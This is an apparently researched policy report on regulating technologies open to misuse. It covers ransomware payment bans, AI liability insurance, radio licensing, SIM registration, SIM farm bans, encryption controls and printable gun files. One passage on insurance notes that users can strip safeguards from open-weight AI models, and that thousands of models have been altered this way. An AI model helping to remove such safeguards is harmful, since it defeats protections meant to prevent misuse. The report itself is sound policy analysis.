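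On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) called the ban the first of its kind. The government plans to include it in the National Security Bill, but the announcement gave no start date or penalties.

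The government also dropped parts of its earlier plan. Officials had wanted every victim to report attacks, and those outside the ban to notify the government before paying so that it could block illegal payments (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Under the new plan, only medium and large organisations must report an attack, within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. They need to disclose a payment only after making it.

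The partial ban might not reduce attacks much. Suppose a quarter of victims pay an average of $400,000, so an attack earns $100,000 on average, and the ban covers a tenth of possible victims. If everyone obeys the ban but attackers cannot tell which organisations it covers, they would still earn an average of $90,000 per attack. They would have little reason to stop, and would attack the covered organisations as often as any others. If attackers can tell, they may leave those organisations alone and attack private firms instead.

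The government doesn't plan to publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered, although attackers can easily recognise a hospital or a school. Many ransomware attackers also break into whatever systems they can and only then work out whom they have reached.

Insurers have long opposed bans on ransom payments. Pain and Noordhoek (2022), in *Ransomware*, call such bans blunt and potentially ineffective. Insurers have a commercial interest in this argument, but a ban does put a heavy burden on some victims. A hospital without usable backups may have to choose between breaking the law and cancelling treatment. The planned ban would therefore be easier to justify if the organisations it covers could restore their systems without paying. The government has promised £90 million for cyber security support, but the money is for small and medium-sized businesses, most of which the ban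 would not cover.

### What insurers have done about losses from AI

Most business insurance policies were written without AI in mind. If a firm's AI system causes a loss and the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. The industry calls this exposure "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with the period when ordinary property policies turned out to cover computer attacks. Insurers also worry about correlated losses. In one of Lyons's examples, a faulty AI inspection system on a production line passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices.

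In 2025 some insurers began writing broad AI exclusions into their policies. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, which covers injuries and damage that a business causes to others. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each one removes:

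- The broadest excludes injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI.
- A narrower version excludes only defamation and similar harms.
- The third excludes injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work.

More insurers have been filing with state regulators to use these exclusions, but Jergler reported in July that it was too early to know how widely they would apply them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to strengthen the US market for AI insurance.

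Other insurers have started to cover AI explicitly. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's insurers for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. LawAI lists Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company among Armilla's competitors. Some British insurers have added wording that confirms cover, while American insurers have concentrated on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

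These policies mostly concern ordinary business losses, and a very large disaster would be harder to insure. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and existing policies usually exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) adds that there may be no single insurer with enough capacity.

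### Why published weights are hard to insure

Insurers can sometimes price rare disasters with very little data. In the United States, one specialised group insures nuclear power plants against claims from the public. Its engineers inspect each plant regularly, and the group charges more for plants they consider less safe. According to a 1981 study that Trout cites, insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Later accident data fitted the insurers' figure better.

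The insurer of a closed AI model could similarly ask how the developer detects misuse, review incidents each year, and require the developer to block certain users or fix a weakness after the first claim. None of this is possible with copies of an open-weight model that other people run. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the developer cannot monitor their use centrally or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can remove the model's safeguards, and that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to do this.

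An insurer doesn't know how many people use an open-weight model or for what, so it can't estimate how often claims will arise. It also can't easily limit the size of the loss, because every copy has the same weakness and the developer can't repair them all. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an insurer cannot rationally offer cover when it cannot assess either the probability or the size of a loss. An insurer could limit its own risk by covering only claims made within a year, but the copies would remain in use after the policy ended, and the insurer could refuse to renew it.

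Before release, insurers could still require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities, remove some material from its training data, or delay publication. After release, the developer can look for altered versions on public websites and learn from misuse of similar closed models, but this reveals only part of what people do with the weights. Companies that run an open-weight model for their own customers are easier to insure because they can watch how people use it and change or withdraw their service.

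The victim of a crime committed with an open-weight model may also have insurance. That insurer can demand better security from its customer, but it has no contract with the developer, so it cannot require the developer to take more care. It could sue the developer to recover what it paid out, and would then have to persuade a court that the developer was legally responsible for what a stranger did with the model.

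## What happened when users had to be licensed or identified?

The United States began licensing radio transmitters in 1912, mainly to stop stations from interfering with each other and partly to stop hoaxes. Most countries now require people to identify themselves before using a prepaid mobile phone, but nobody has shown that this reduces crime. In 2026 Britain banned devices that hold many SIM cards, a narrower restriction that does not apply to ordinary phones. It is too early to know whether the ban works.

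### Amateur radio before 1912

In the first years of radio, any American could build a transmitter and use it without permission. Thousands of amateurs, many of them schoolboys, used the same airwaves as merchant ships, the navy and commercial stations. Most transmitters used an electric spark, which spread the signal across a wide range of wavelengths, so a strong amateur station could block a ship's message even if the two were tuned to different wavelengths.

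A radio message also carried no proof of who had sent it. The Nike Warrior's *The shipping acts* (2012), a short history on an anonymous blog, describes amateurs forging naval messages and sending fake distress calls. The source is weak, but Congress did later make sending such messages a specific offence. Amateurs replied that the navy's own outdated equipment partly caused its interference problems.

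In 1910 Congress required certain ships to carry radios but did not divide up the wavelengths. The First Amendment Encyclopedia calls the sinking of the Titanic in April 1912 the impetus for the Radio Act. It says that interference from amateurs delayed the ship's distress signal, but interference can't have mattered much to the rescue. The Carpathia, which picked up the survivors, received the call within about ten minutes of the first transmission, and the nearer Californian missed it because its only radio operator had gone to bed. Amateurs were also blamed for confusion on shore, where newspapers printed a false report that the Titanic was under tow to Halifax.

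The disaster probably affected the law's timing more than its content. Congress was already considering bills to license radio stations, and less than two weeks before the sinking, the Senate had approved an international treaty requiring governments to license radio stations on ships.

### What the Radio Act restricted

*An Act To regulate radio communication* (1912), usually called the Radio Act, made it an offence to transmit across state lines by radio without a federal licence. It exempted stations whose signals stayed within one state and did not interfere with messages from outside. Listeners needed no licence, because Congress had dropped a clause that would have covered receivers.

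| Rule | Main problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| Licences for stations and their operators | Interference, and not knowing who was transmitting |
| Ordinary stations kept out of the range from 600 to 1,600 metres | Naval and military use |
| Amateurs limited to 200 metres or less, and to 1 kilowatt | Scarce wavelengths |
| Amateurs near a naval or military station limited to half a kilowatt | Naval and military use |
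| Ban on malicious interference | Deliberate disruption |
| Ban on false signals, with up to five years in prison for a false distress call | Hoaxes and fraud |

Only the last two rules were aimed at wrongdoing, and both were ordinary policing. The limit on wavelengths applied equally to hoaxers and honest amateurs, since an honest signal on a busy wavelength blocks other people's messages as much as a false one does. W2PA, an amateur-radio history site, explains how Congress arrived at the 200-metre limit. Ships used wavelengths up to about 600 metres because their size limited the length of their antennas. Engineers considered wavelengths shorter than about 250 metres mostly useless, and Congress gave those to the amateurs.

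Crime was therefore a minor reason for the act. Scarce spectrum and naval interests explain most of its provisions, and it would probably have looked much the same if no amateur had ever faked a distress call. The act is thus a poor precedent for licensing a technology in which one person's lawful use does not interfere with anyone else's.

Nobody appears to have counted hoax messages before and after 1912, so the act's effect on them is unknown. It did push amateurs, the users Congress favoured least, onto short waves, which engineers had wrongly undervalued. In December 1921 a listener in Scotland picked up American amateurs transmitting at around 200 metres, and two years later amateurs held two-way conversations across the Atlantic on about half that wavelength. Congress had unknowingly given them some of the most valuable wavelengths, which suggests the government was poor at judging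 which uses of a new technology would matter.

The licence also gave the government less control than it appeared to. In 1923 a federal appeals court held that the commerce secretary had to license any qualified applicant, and in 1926 another federal court held that he could not make a station keep to its assigned wavelength. Broadcasters then changed wavelength as they liked until Congress passed a stronger law in 1927. The government had gone much further in wartime, when it ordered every amateur station to close in April 1917 and did not let amateurs transmit again until 1919. A list of licence holders probably made that order easier to enforce.

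### How SIM registration works

A SIM card is the small chip that identifies a customer to a mobile network. Customers with a monthly contract have usually given the operator a name and bank details, but a shop can sell a prepaid card to a stranger for cash. Compulsory registration is meant to close this gap, much as France made telegram senders prove their identity from 1851. It usually works like this:

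1. The buyer shows an identity document. In more than a dozen countries the buyer must also provide biometric data such as a fingerprint or photograph, according to TeleGeography's *Liberty vs Security*.
2. The operator stores the name with the phone number, and in some countries checks it against a government database.
3. The operator cuts off any card that has no registered name.
4. When police investigate a threat or a scam, they ask the operator who registered the number.

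The police thus learn who registered the card, which helps them only if that person made the call or can say who did.

*Mandatory 'real name' registration by prepaid SIM card users*, an older page from GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, counted around 90 countries that required this registration. By 2020, about 155 did. The United States and Britain are among the exceptions.

### Does registration reduce crime?

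GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) found no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. The GSMA is the mobile operators' trade body and has an interest in this conclusion, because operators pay for registration and lose the customers who don't complete it. ENACT (2020), a research project on organised crime in Africa, has no such interest and also found no evidence that registration reduces crime or helps the police. The law article *Missed connections* describes governments' evidence as largely anecdotal and adds that some case studies contradict it.

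*UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*, from the civil liberties group Statewatch, goes further and concludes that registration has no direct effect on crime. This is too strong, because a lack of evidence for an effect does not show that there is none. Governments usually apply the rule to a whole country at once, so there is no unregistered region to compare. They also tend to adopt it when crime is rising, and few have published data that would let anyone separate the rule's effect from other changes. A modest benefit could easily go unnoticed, though a large one should have been visible somewhere among 155 countries.

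### Mexico's three attempts

Mexico has tried registration three times, mostly to stop extortion by telephone. The first register began in 2009. Users could enrol by text message, with little checking, and some registered their phones in the name of the president, Felipe Calderón. Mexico repealed the register three years later. In a 2013 report quoted by Statewatch, the GSMA said an official assessment had found that the register had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted.

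*From anonymity to accountability*, a blog post by the telecoms software company Cerillion, says that extortion rose by 40 percent while the register existed, and that some extortionists used up to 18 SIM cards. The increase doesn't show that registration caused extortion, since organised crime was growing for other reasons and victims may have reported extortion more often. But it's hard to reconcile with the hope that the register would sharply reduce extortion. Many of the calls came from prisons, where a caller could use a phone that someone else had registered.

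In 2021 Congress created a second register, this time with biometric data such as fingerprints. The Supreme Court struck it down in April 2022, before it began operating, because it intruded disproportionately on privacy. Claudia Sheinbaum's government later revived the idea. Reforma (2025) reported a proposal to link each line to an official identity document, or to a passport for foreigners.

Mexico's scheme, the third, started on 9 January 2026. Mexico Business News' *CRT Issues Rules for Linking Mobile Lines to CURP, Photo ID* (2026) explains that every line must be linked to a person or company, and that the operators hold the data. The CURP is the country's population registry code. One person can register up to ten lines, and parents must register their children's phones, according to El Cronista's *Suspensión masiva de números de celular*. People who do not register face no fine,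 but they lose their service.

Take-up was uneven. El Cronista's *Bloquearán todos los números de teléfono que no cumplan con este trámite* reported that some people refused because they distrusted the scheme and others did not know what would happen if they ignored it. On 30 June, the original deadline, the regulator published changes to its rules, which Suprema Corte's *Síntesis del Diario Oficial de la Federación* (2026) lists. The regulator replaced the single deadline for prepaid lines with a series from August to December, depending on the last digit of the number. Selecciones reports that operators must suspend an unregistered line within 72 hours of its deadline, though the phone can still make emergency calls and receive earthquake alerts.

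There are no results yet because the last deadlines fall in December 2026. The new scheme checks identity more carefully than the 2009 scheme did, and its ten-line limit makes it harder for one person to collect cards. It would not stop a determined extortionist, who could get 18 cards by using two identities instead of one.

### False names, excluded users and leaked data

Criminals can get a registered SIM card without giving their own name. They can steal a phone, pay someone to register a card for them, or use a forged or stolen document. In 2023 the Philippine National Bureau of Investigation told senators that it had registered a SIM card with a picture of a monkey. Better checks make this harder, but they don't help when a genuine document belongs to someone who has died. ENACT warned in 2020 that Tanzania's law did not require operators to cancel a card when the state issued a death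 certificate for its holder.

Registration can also encourage a black market in SIM cards registered under other people's names, and Philstar (2022) discusses Pakistan as an example. The person named on the registration may become the first suspect in a crime, so the rule can make an innocent person easier to accuse than the offender. Customer checks by companies that rent out computing power for AI would have the same weakness if customers could sign up under someone else's name.

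People without identity documents are the most likely to lose access. The GSMA estimates that about a billion people may have no formal identification, a particular problem for women and girls, and its *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* mentions that refugees are also at risk. A poor family that only wants to call relatives has less reason than an extortionist to find a way round the rule, and may go without a phone instead.

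Everyone who does register takes on a new risk, because the records are worth stealing. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* describes a leak in Indonesia, where a hacker called Bjorka advertised 1.3 billion SIM registrations with names, phone numbers and national identity numbers. That is several times the country's population, presumably because many people had registered more than one card. Such data would help fraudsters write convincing messages to chosen victims, and fraud is one of the crimes registration is supposed to prevent.

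Few governments have withdrawn SIM-card registration rules. Mauritius withdrew its 2023 rules in December 2024 and required operators to delete the photographs they had stored, according to Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens*.

### Britain's ban on SIM farms

A SIM farm is a device that holds many SIM cards and uses them to make calls or send texts in bulk. Fraudsters use SIM farms to create fake online accounts and to message huge numbers of people about a missed parcel or a suspicious payment. These scams can be profitable even if they fool very few recipients. When the government consulted on a ban in 2023, anyone could buy a SIM farm cheaply on popular online marketplaces, often without proving who they were.

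The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm, which it defines as a device that can use five or more physical SIM cards for calls or messages. The definition excludes devices that only carry data. The penalty is a fine, unlimited in England and Wales and up to £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland, with no prison sentence.

A person with a good reason or lawful authority has a defence. The act lists broadcasting, public transport, running or maintaining a communications network, and tracking freight as examples of good reasons, but others can count. A supplier must take reasonable steps to check that the buyer has a good reason, and record the buyer's name and address and the steps it took. The accused has to prove the defence, a heavier burden than under the same act's ban on car-theft devices.

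The exceptions to the SIM farm offence came largely from the consultation. The UK government's *Preventing the use of SIM farms for fraud* (2023) received 50 responses, 15 of them from broadcasters, who combine several mobile connections to send live pictures. It reports the views of 44 respondents on the first definition of a SIM farm, 34 of whom disagreed with it. Some asked for a licensing scheme instead. The government replied that licences would burden businesses more than an offence with exemptions for lawful uses.

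The act became law on 29 April 2026, and the government planned to bring the offences into force six months later. In July, the Home Office's *Possession and supply of SIM farms* (2026) gave police and the public guidance. The ban was in force by 3 November, according to the fraud minister, Lord Hanson, quoted in Jackson (2026), *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*.

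The same article reports eight arrests and the recovery of more than a million stolen card details. These followed a tip from the operator VodafoneThree, which had identified suspected SIM farms on its network. Police could already arrest people for fraud, so these were not results of the ban. The new offences allow a charge without proof of a particular scam. Baldock (2026), in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*, quotes the National Crime Agency as saying that the offences strengthen its ability to protect the public. They may well do so, but nobody has yet published figures on prosecutions or on scam texts since the ban began.

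Fraudsters have several ways around the ban. Respondents to the consultation suggested that they could wire together several four-card devices, or use apps that pay people for their unused text messages. They could also switch to eSIMs, which are downloadable profiles that replace a physical card. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), one speaker warned that a law written for "yesterday's technology" would only move the problem to eSIMs. The act partly addresses this by letting ministers extend the definition through regulations and, separately, ban other articles made or adapted for fraud over communications networks. The government left eSIMs out at first because it had too little evidence about a complex and fast-changing technology. Respondents had also warned that a single smartphone can hold up to eight eSIMs, so a limit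 based only on the number of eSIMs could have criminalised ordinary phone owners. British law also does little about messages and calls from abroad.

### Identifying everyone or banning one device

| | SIM registration | SIM farm ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful users affected | Almost everyone with a prepaid phone | Businesses that use or sell multi-SIM devices |
| Main burden | Showing documents, losing anonymity, risk of leaks | Being ready to prove a good reason, keeping sales records |
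| Easiest evasion | A card in someone else's name | eSIMs, messaging apps or senders abroad |
| Evidence of less crime | None convincing after many years | None yet |

The ban on SIM farms is easier to justify than registration, mainly because it burdens lawful users so little. Even a small reduction in fraud could justify the ban, whereas registration would need a large benefit to make up for its effect on millions of people. A SIM farm is nearly a separable component because ordinary phone users don't need one, although the broadcasters' objections show that the separation is not perfect.

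SIM registration and a ban on SIM farms also deal with different crimes. An extortionist who threatens one family needs only one phone, so a ban on SIM farms would not stop him, but registration might help trace him if he is careless. A mass-texting gang needs hundreds of cards, so a limit on cards per person would raise its costs. Four respondents to the British consultation wanted some form of registration or verification for this reason.

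Mobile operators can make mass texting harder without identifying their customers. In July 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, told them to limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM can send and to block known scam numbers and links, according to Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators*. Volume limits affect fraudsters whether they use physical or virtual SIMs, and most customers would never reach the limits. The limits will also make the ban harder to evaluate, because if scam texts fall in 2027, either measure could be the cause.

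## Can a government restrict a technology that can be copied as a file?

Governments have rarely managed to erase a useful file once many people have copied it. The United States has tried to limit encryption software, designs for printable guns, and Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency. Determined users could still get all three, but the limits on encryption and Tornado Cash discouraged large companies from offering them to ordinary customers.

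Britain's SIM farm ban covers a device that someone has to make, ship and sell. Anyone can copy a file at almost no cost, and deleting one copy does nothing to the others. A government that restricts a file may have one of three aims, which are often confused:

- **Erasing copies**, so that nobody can use the file.
- **Slowing its spread**, so that fewer people get it, or get it later.
- **Keeping mainstream firms from offering the tool**, so that people who do not go looking for it never use it.

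A restriction can fail completely at erasing copies and still keep the tool out of most people's hands.

### American export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and an attacker without it can try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that could try all 40-bit keys in an hour would take about seven and a half years to try all 56-bit keys. For 128-bit keys it would take about 3.5 × 10²² years, far longer than the age of the universe.

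Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but exporting strong encryption required a licence. The government treated most of it as a munition until 1996, when it moved commercial products to the Commerce Department's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes both systems. From 1992, companies could export many products fairly easily if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using idle time on about 120 computers.

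The rules were much less effective against free software. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Because the rules did not cover printed books, his supporters published PGP's source code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

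### How the Clipper chip worked

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police decrypt them with legal authority. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) made the design a voluntary federal standard. It worked like this:

1. Each chip had its own serial number and a permanent "unit key". The government split the unit key into two halves and gave them to two agencies, so neither could use it alone.
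2. When a call began, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit key for that call.
3. Each chip sent the other a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the call's key, encrypted with the chip's unit key, along with the serial number and a checksum for detecting errors. The chip encrypted the whole block with another key that all Clipper chips shared.
4. The receiving chip verified the checksum and would not decrypt the call if it was wrong.
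5. Police with a wiretap order recorded the call, used the shared key to read the serial number, and asked both agencies for their halves of the unit key.
6. They combined the halves, recovered the call's key and decrypted the conversation.

In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze, who later wrote the retrospective *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, found a way around step 4. The checksum had only 16 bits, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. The call would then have Clipper's strong encryption, but the block would contain nothing the police could use. Finding a block that passed took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for most telephone calls but could have worked for email.

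The government kept the encryption method secret until 1998, so outside experts could not properly examine it. According to a Federal Register notice, 7 federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals were concerned that the government had proposed the standard without announcing details of the escrow system. The agencies' stores of keys would also have been valuable targets for spies and corrupt officials.

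The government told critics that the standard was voluntary and that it would not propose laws to limit encryption, which left criminals free to use something else. Lawful buyers also had little reason to choose Clipper, especially foreign companies, which did not want equipment that American agencies could unlock. Crypto Museum describes an AT&T telephone device as the first and only product to use the chip. AT&T had planned to sell the device with ordinary encryption until the government persuaded the company to switch to Clipper, so the chip briefly kept one mainstream firm from offering encryption that the police could not read.

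### The case for police access

The police had a serious argument. A judge can authorise a wiretap after finding good reason to suspect someone, and encryption can make that order useless. If a house is locked, officers can at least break down the door. Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, had a laptop with encrypted files about a plan to blow up airliners over the Pacific. Investigators decrypted them, but better software might have kept them secret.

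Encryption also prevents crime. In *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who supported Clipper, lists protection against corporate espionage and eavesdroppers among its uses. Encryption is therefore a form of hardening, and any weakness built in for the police could also help thieves.

Warnings that encryption would defeat wiretaps proved right, but later than predicted. The American courts' annual wiretap report recorded encryption in 16 wiretaps that ended in 2001, and police could still read the messages in all of them. In 2019 police encountered it in 464 wiretaps and failed to read the messages in 438. These figures probably understate the problem, because investigators are unlikely to seek a wiretap they expect to be useless. They do not measure how many cases failed as a result, since police may have had other evidence.

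### Why the United States relaxed its rules

By the late 1990s, buyers abroad could easily find strong encryption made outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, 149 more than a survey in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong methods that American companies could not freely export. A count of products does not show how many people used them, and one of the researchers worked for a company that sold encryption software. But it was hard to argue that American export controls kept strong encryption from a foreign criminal or government that wanted it. George Washington University, where most of the team worked, says the survey "arguably" led to changes in the rules.

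The controls also faced a challenge in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program as a graduate student, and the government told him he needed a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one in his favour, though it did not protect all software. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to each other. It found that the licensing rules gave officials too much power to block such speech in advance, with no firm deadline and no review by a judge.

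*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often suggest. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then changed its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without deciding it. Bernstein challenged the new rules until 2003, when a judge dismissed his remaining claims. A different appeals court held in 2000 that encryption source code was protected speech, but it left open whether the export rules were constitutional.

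The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export consumer encryption products with keys of any length after a single government review, and programmers could publish open-source encryption online if they notified the government. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the controls that remained: review before sale, reporting after export, and licences that let the government examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations.

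The controls at most slowed the spread of strong encryption among people who wanted it. They had more effect on mainstream firms, which for most of the 1990s sold weaker products abroad than at home. This probably helped intelligence agencies read some foreign messages, though outsiders cannot measure how much. But much web software kept the old weak settings after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force about a third of encrypted websites to use them.

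### Breaking into criminals' phone networks

Police later got around encryption by targeting companies that sold encrypted phones mainly to criminals. EncroChat charged about €1,500 for six months' service on a modified phone that could send encrypted messages and quickly erase its contents. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators gained access to its servers and sent the phones malicious software that copied messages from the devices, so the investigators did not need to break the encryption.

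Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) reports 6,558 arrests worldwide by June 2023, including 197 of high-value targets. The Hacker News' *EncroChat Bust Leads to 6,558 Criminals' Arrests and €900 Million Seizure* (2023) adds that investigators analysed more than 115 million conversations among at least 60,000 users. It also reports that courts had imposed 7,134 years of prison sentences.

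In early 2021 Belgian, Dutch and French police intercepted messages on Sky ECC, a similar service with about 170,000 users. Belgian police arrested 48 people on the first day of raids that March, and prosecutors in several countries have since used the messages in many cases.

The FBI went further with Anom, a phone company it secretly controlled. Each Anom phone attached a hidden key to every message, which let investigators decrypt a copy. This was technically close to Clipper, except that users did not know about it. Police were also able to exploit displacement. When Sky ECC closed, many of its customers looked for a replacement, and Anom's active users rose from about 3,000 to 9,000 in three months. Police announced more than 800 arrests in June 2021, after reading 27 million messages.

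These operations show that police can sometimes catch criminals who use encrypted messaging without weakening everyone's encryption. But they worked because criminals had gathered on a few specialised services, where police could target many of them at once. Police would find it much harder to justify copying every message on an ordinary app such as WhatsApp or Signal, where almost all users are innocent. Even EncroChat had users whom nobody had individually suspected, and defendants in several countries have challenged the evidence. It is also hard to tell from the arrests whether organised crime fell.

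### British and European disputes over access

The argument over Clipper has returned, this time over services that billions of people already use. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets ministers require a company to stay technically able to hand over data. Apple responded the next month by withdrawing British users' access to its strongest backup encryption, for which only the customer holds the key. American officials objected that the order reached people outside Britain, and in August they said Britain had agreed to drop it. In October 2025 newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

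In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities require messaging services to scan for images of child sexual abuse, including in encrypted messages. Supporters argue that encrypted services otherwise hide very serious crimes from the companies best placed to detect them. Opponents argue that scanning messages before they are encrypted defeats the purpose of encryption, and that governments could later use the scanning software to look for other things. In November 2025 the member states agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, which they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

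Both disputes are about mainstream firms, since neither government could remove encryption software from the internet. Targeting those firms can be reasonable, because many offenders use whatever is already on their phone, and some would be caught if it were less secure. But more careful offenders would switch to free software, while ordinary customers would lose protection. The danger is real. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

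### Defense Distributed and printable guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company led by Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol made with a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down while the department decided whether publishing them broke the munitions export rules that had once covered encryption. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times and put copies on other websites.

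Defense Distributed sued in 2015. In 2016 an appeals court refused to block the export rules while the case continued. In 2018 the federal government settled and agreed to allow publication. Several states sued to stop the settlement, and a federal judge blocked it on 31 July, the day before the company planned to publish. The government later moved the files to the Commerce Department's export rules, which require a licence to post certain ready-to-print gun files online.

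States also passed laws of their own. New Jersey's 2018 law makes it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. Judge Krause's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) describes how the company adapted:

- It took the files off its website by the end of July 2018, after New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action.
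- From August to November it posted the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards.
- In 2020 it put them back online but began screening visitors. It excludes people outside the United States, as well as people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence.

The law therefore changed what one identifiable company did. It could not remove the copies others had already made, and it is much harder to enforce against an anonymous website abroad.

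On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Defense Distributed. It held that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company had not described its gun files in enough detail for the court to decide whether they were covered, and it had turned down a chance to add more. The ruling leaves open whether gun files are speech, and courts have not yet settled whether AI model weights are. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests that technology companies may benefit from the ruling if they can show that their code is expressive.

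The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something must also be expressive in some further way to be protected. The Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond, as Edwards (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. The order means the justices want to hear the state's side before deciding whether to take the case.

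### Laws that target the printer

Some lawmakers have tried to regulate 3D printers instead of the files. A New York bill, reintroduced in 2025, would have required background checks on people buying printers that could make guns. Much like SIM registration for phone users, the checks would have applied to every buyer. New York instead chose to require changes to the printers.

A law that New York passed in May 2026 will require 3D printers to compare each design with a database of gun parts and refuse to print close matches. The rule is due to start in 2029, but an expert panel can delay it if the technology is not ready, according to Farrar's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. The law also makes it a felony to distribute gun-printing code without gunsmith and federal firearms licences.

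Many colour copiers block the copying of banknotes, which is an encouraging precedent, but gun parts are harder to detect. Copiers detect special patterns that central banks print on banknotes, and most customers never notice the block. A gun part has no such mark, and its maker can change its shape. Farrar notes that many parts look like pipes, hooks and other common objects, so a filter would have to block some lawful prints or miss some guns. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) quotes the head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports the New York and California legislation, as saying "it's not going to work".

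An earlier version of California's bill would have made it a crime for 3D printer owners to disable the blocking software, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that this would effectively outlaw third-party open-source printer software. The law the governor signed on 26 September 2026 omits that offence. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the law depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a standard for the technology. If ASTM has not done so by July 2029, the state can stop checking for one, so the blocking requirement may never take effect.

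### What recoveries of crime guns can show

Police submitted about 1,600 homemade guns from crimes to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News. These figures combine printed guns with guns assembled from kits, and some of the increase may reflect police learning to recognise and report such guns. Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control, collected figures on printed guns alone from about 20 American cities, which rose from just over 30 in 2020 to 325 in 2024. If these counts are roughly right, printed guns are still a small part of the problem but are becoming more common.

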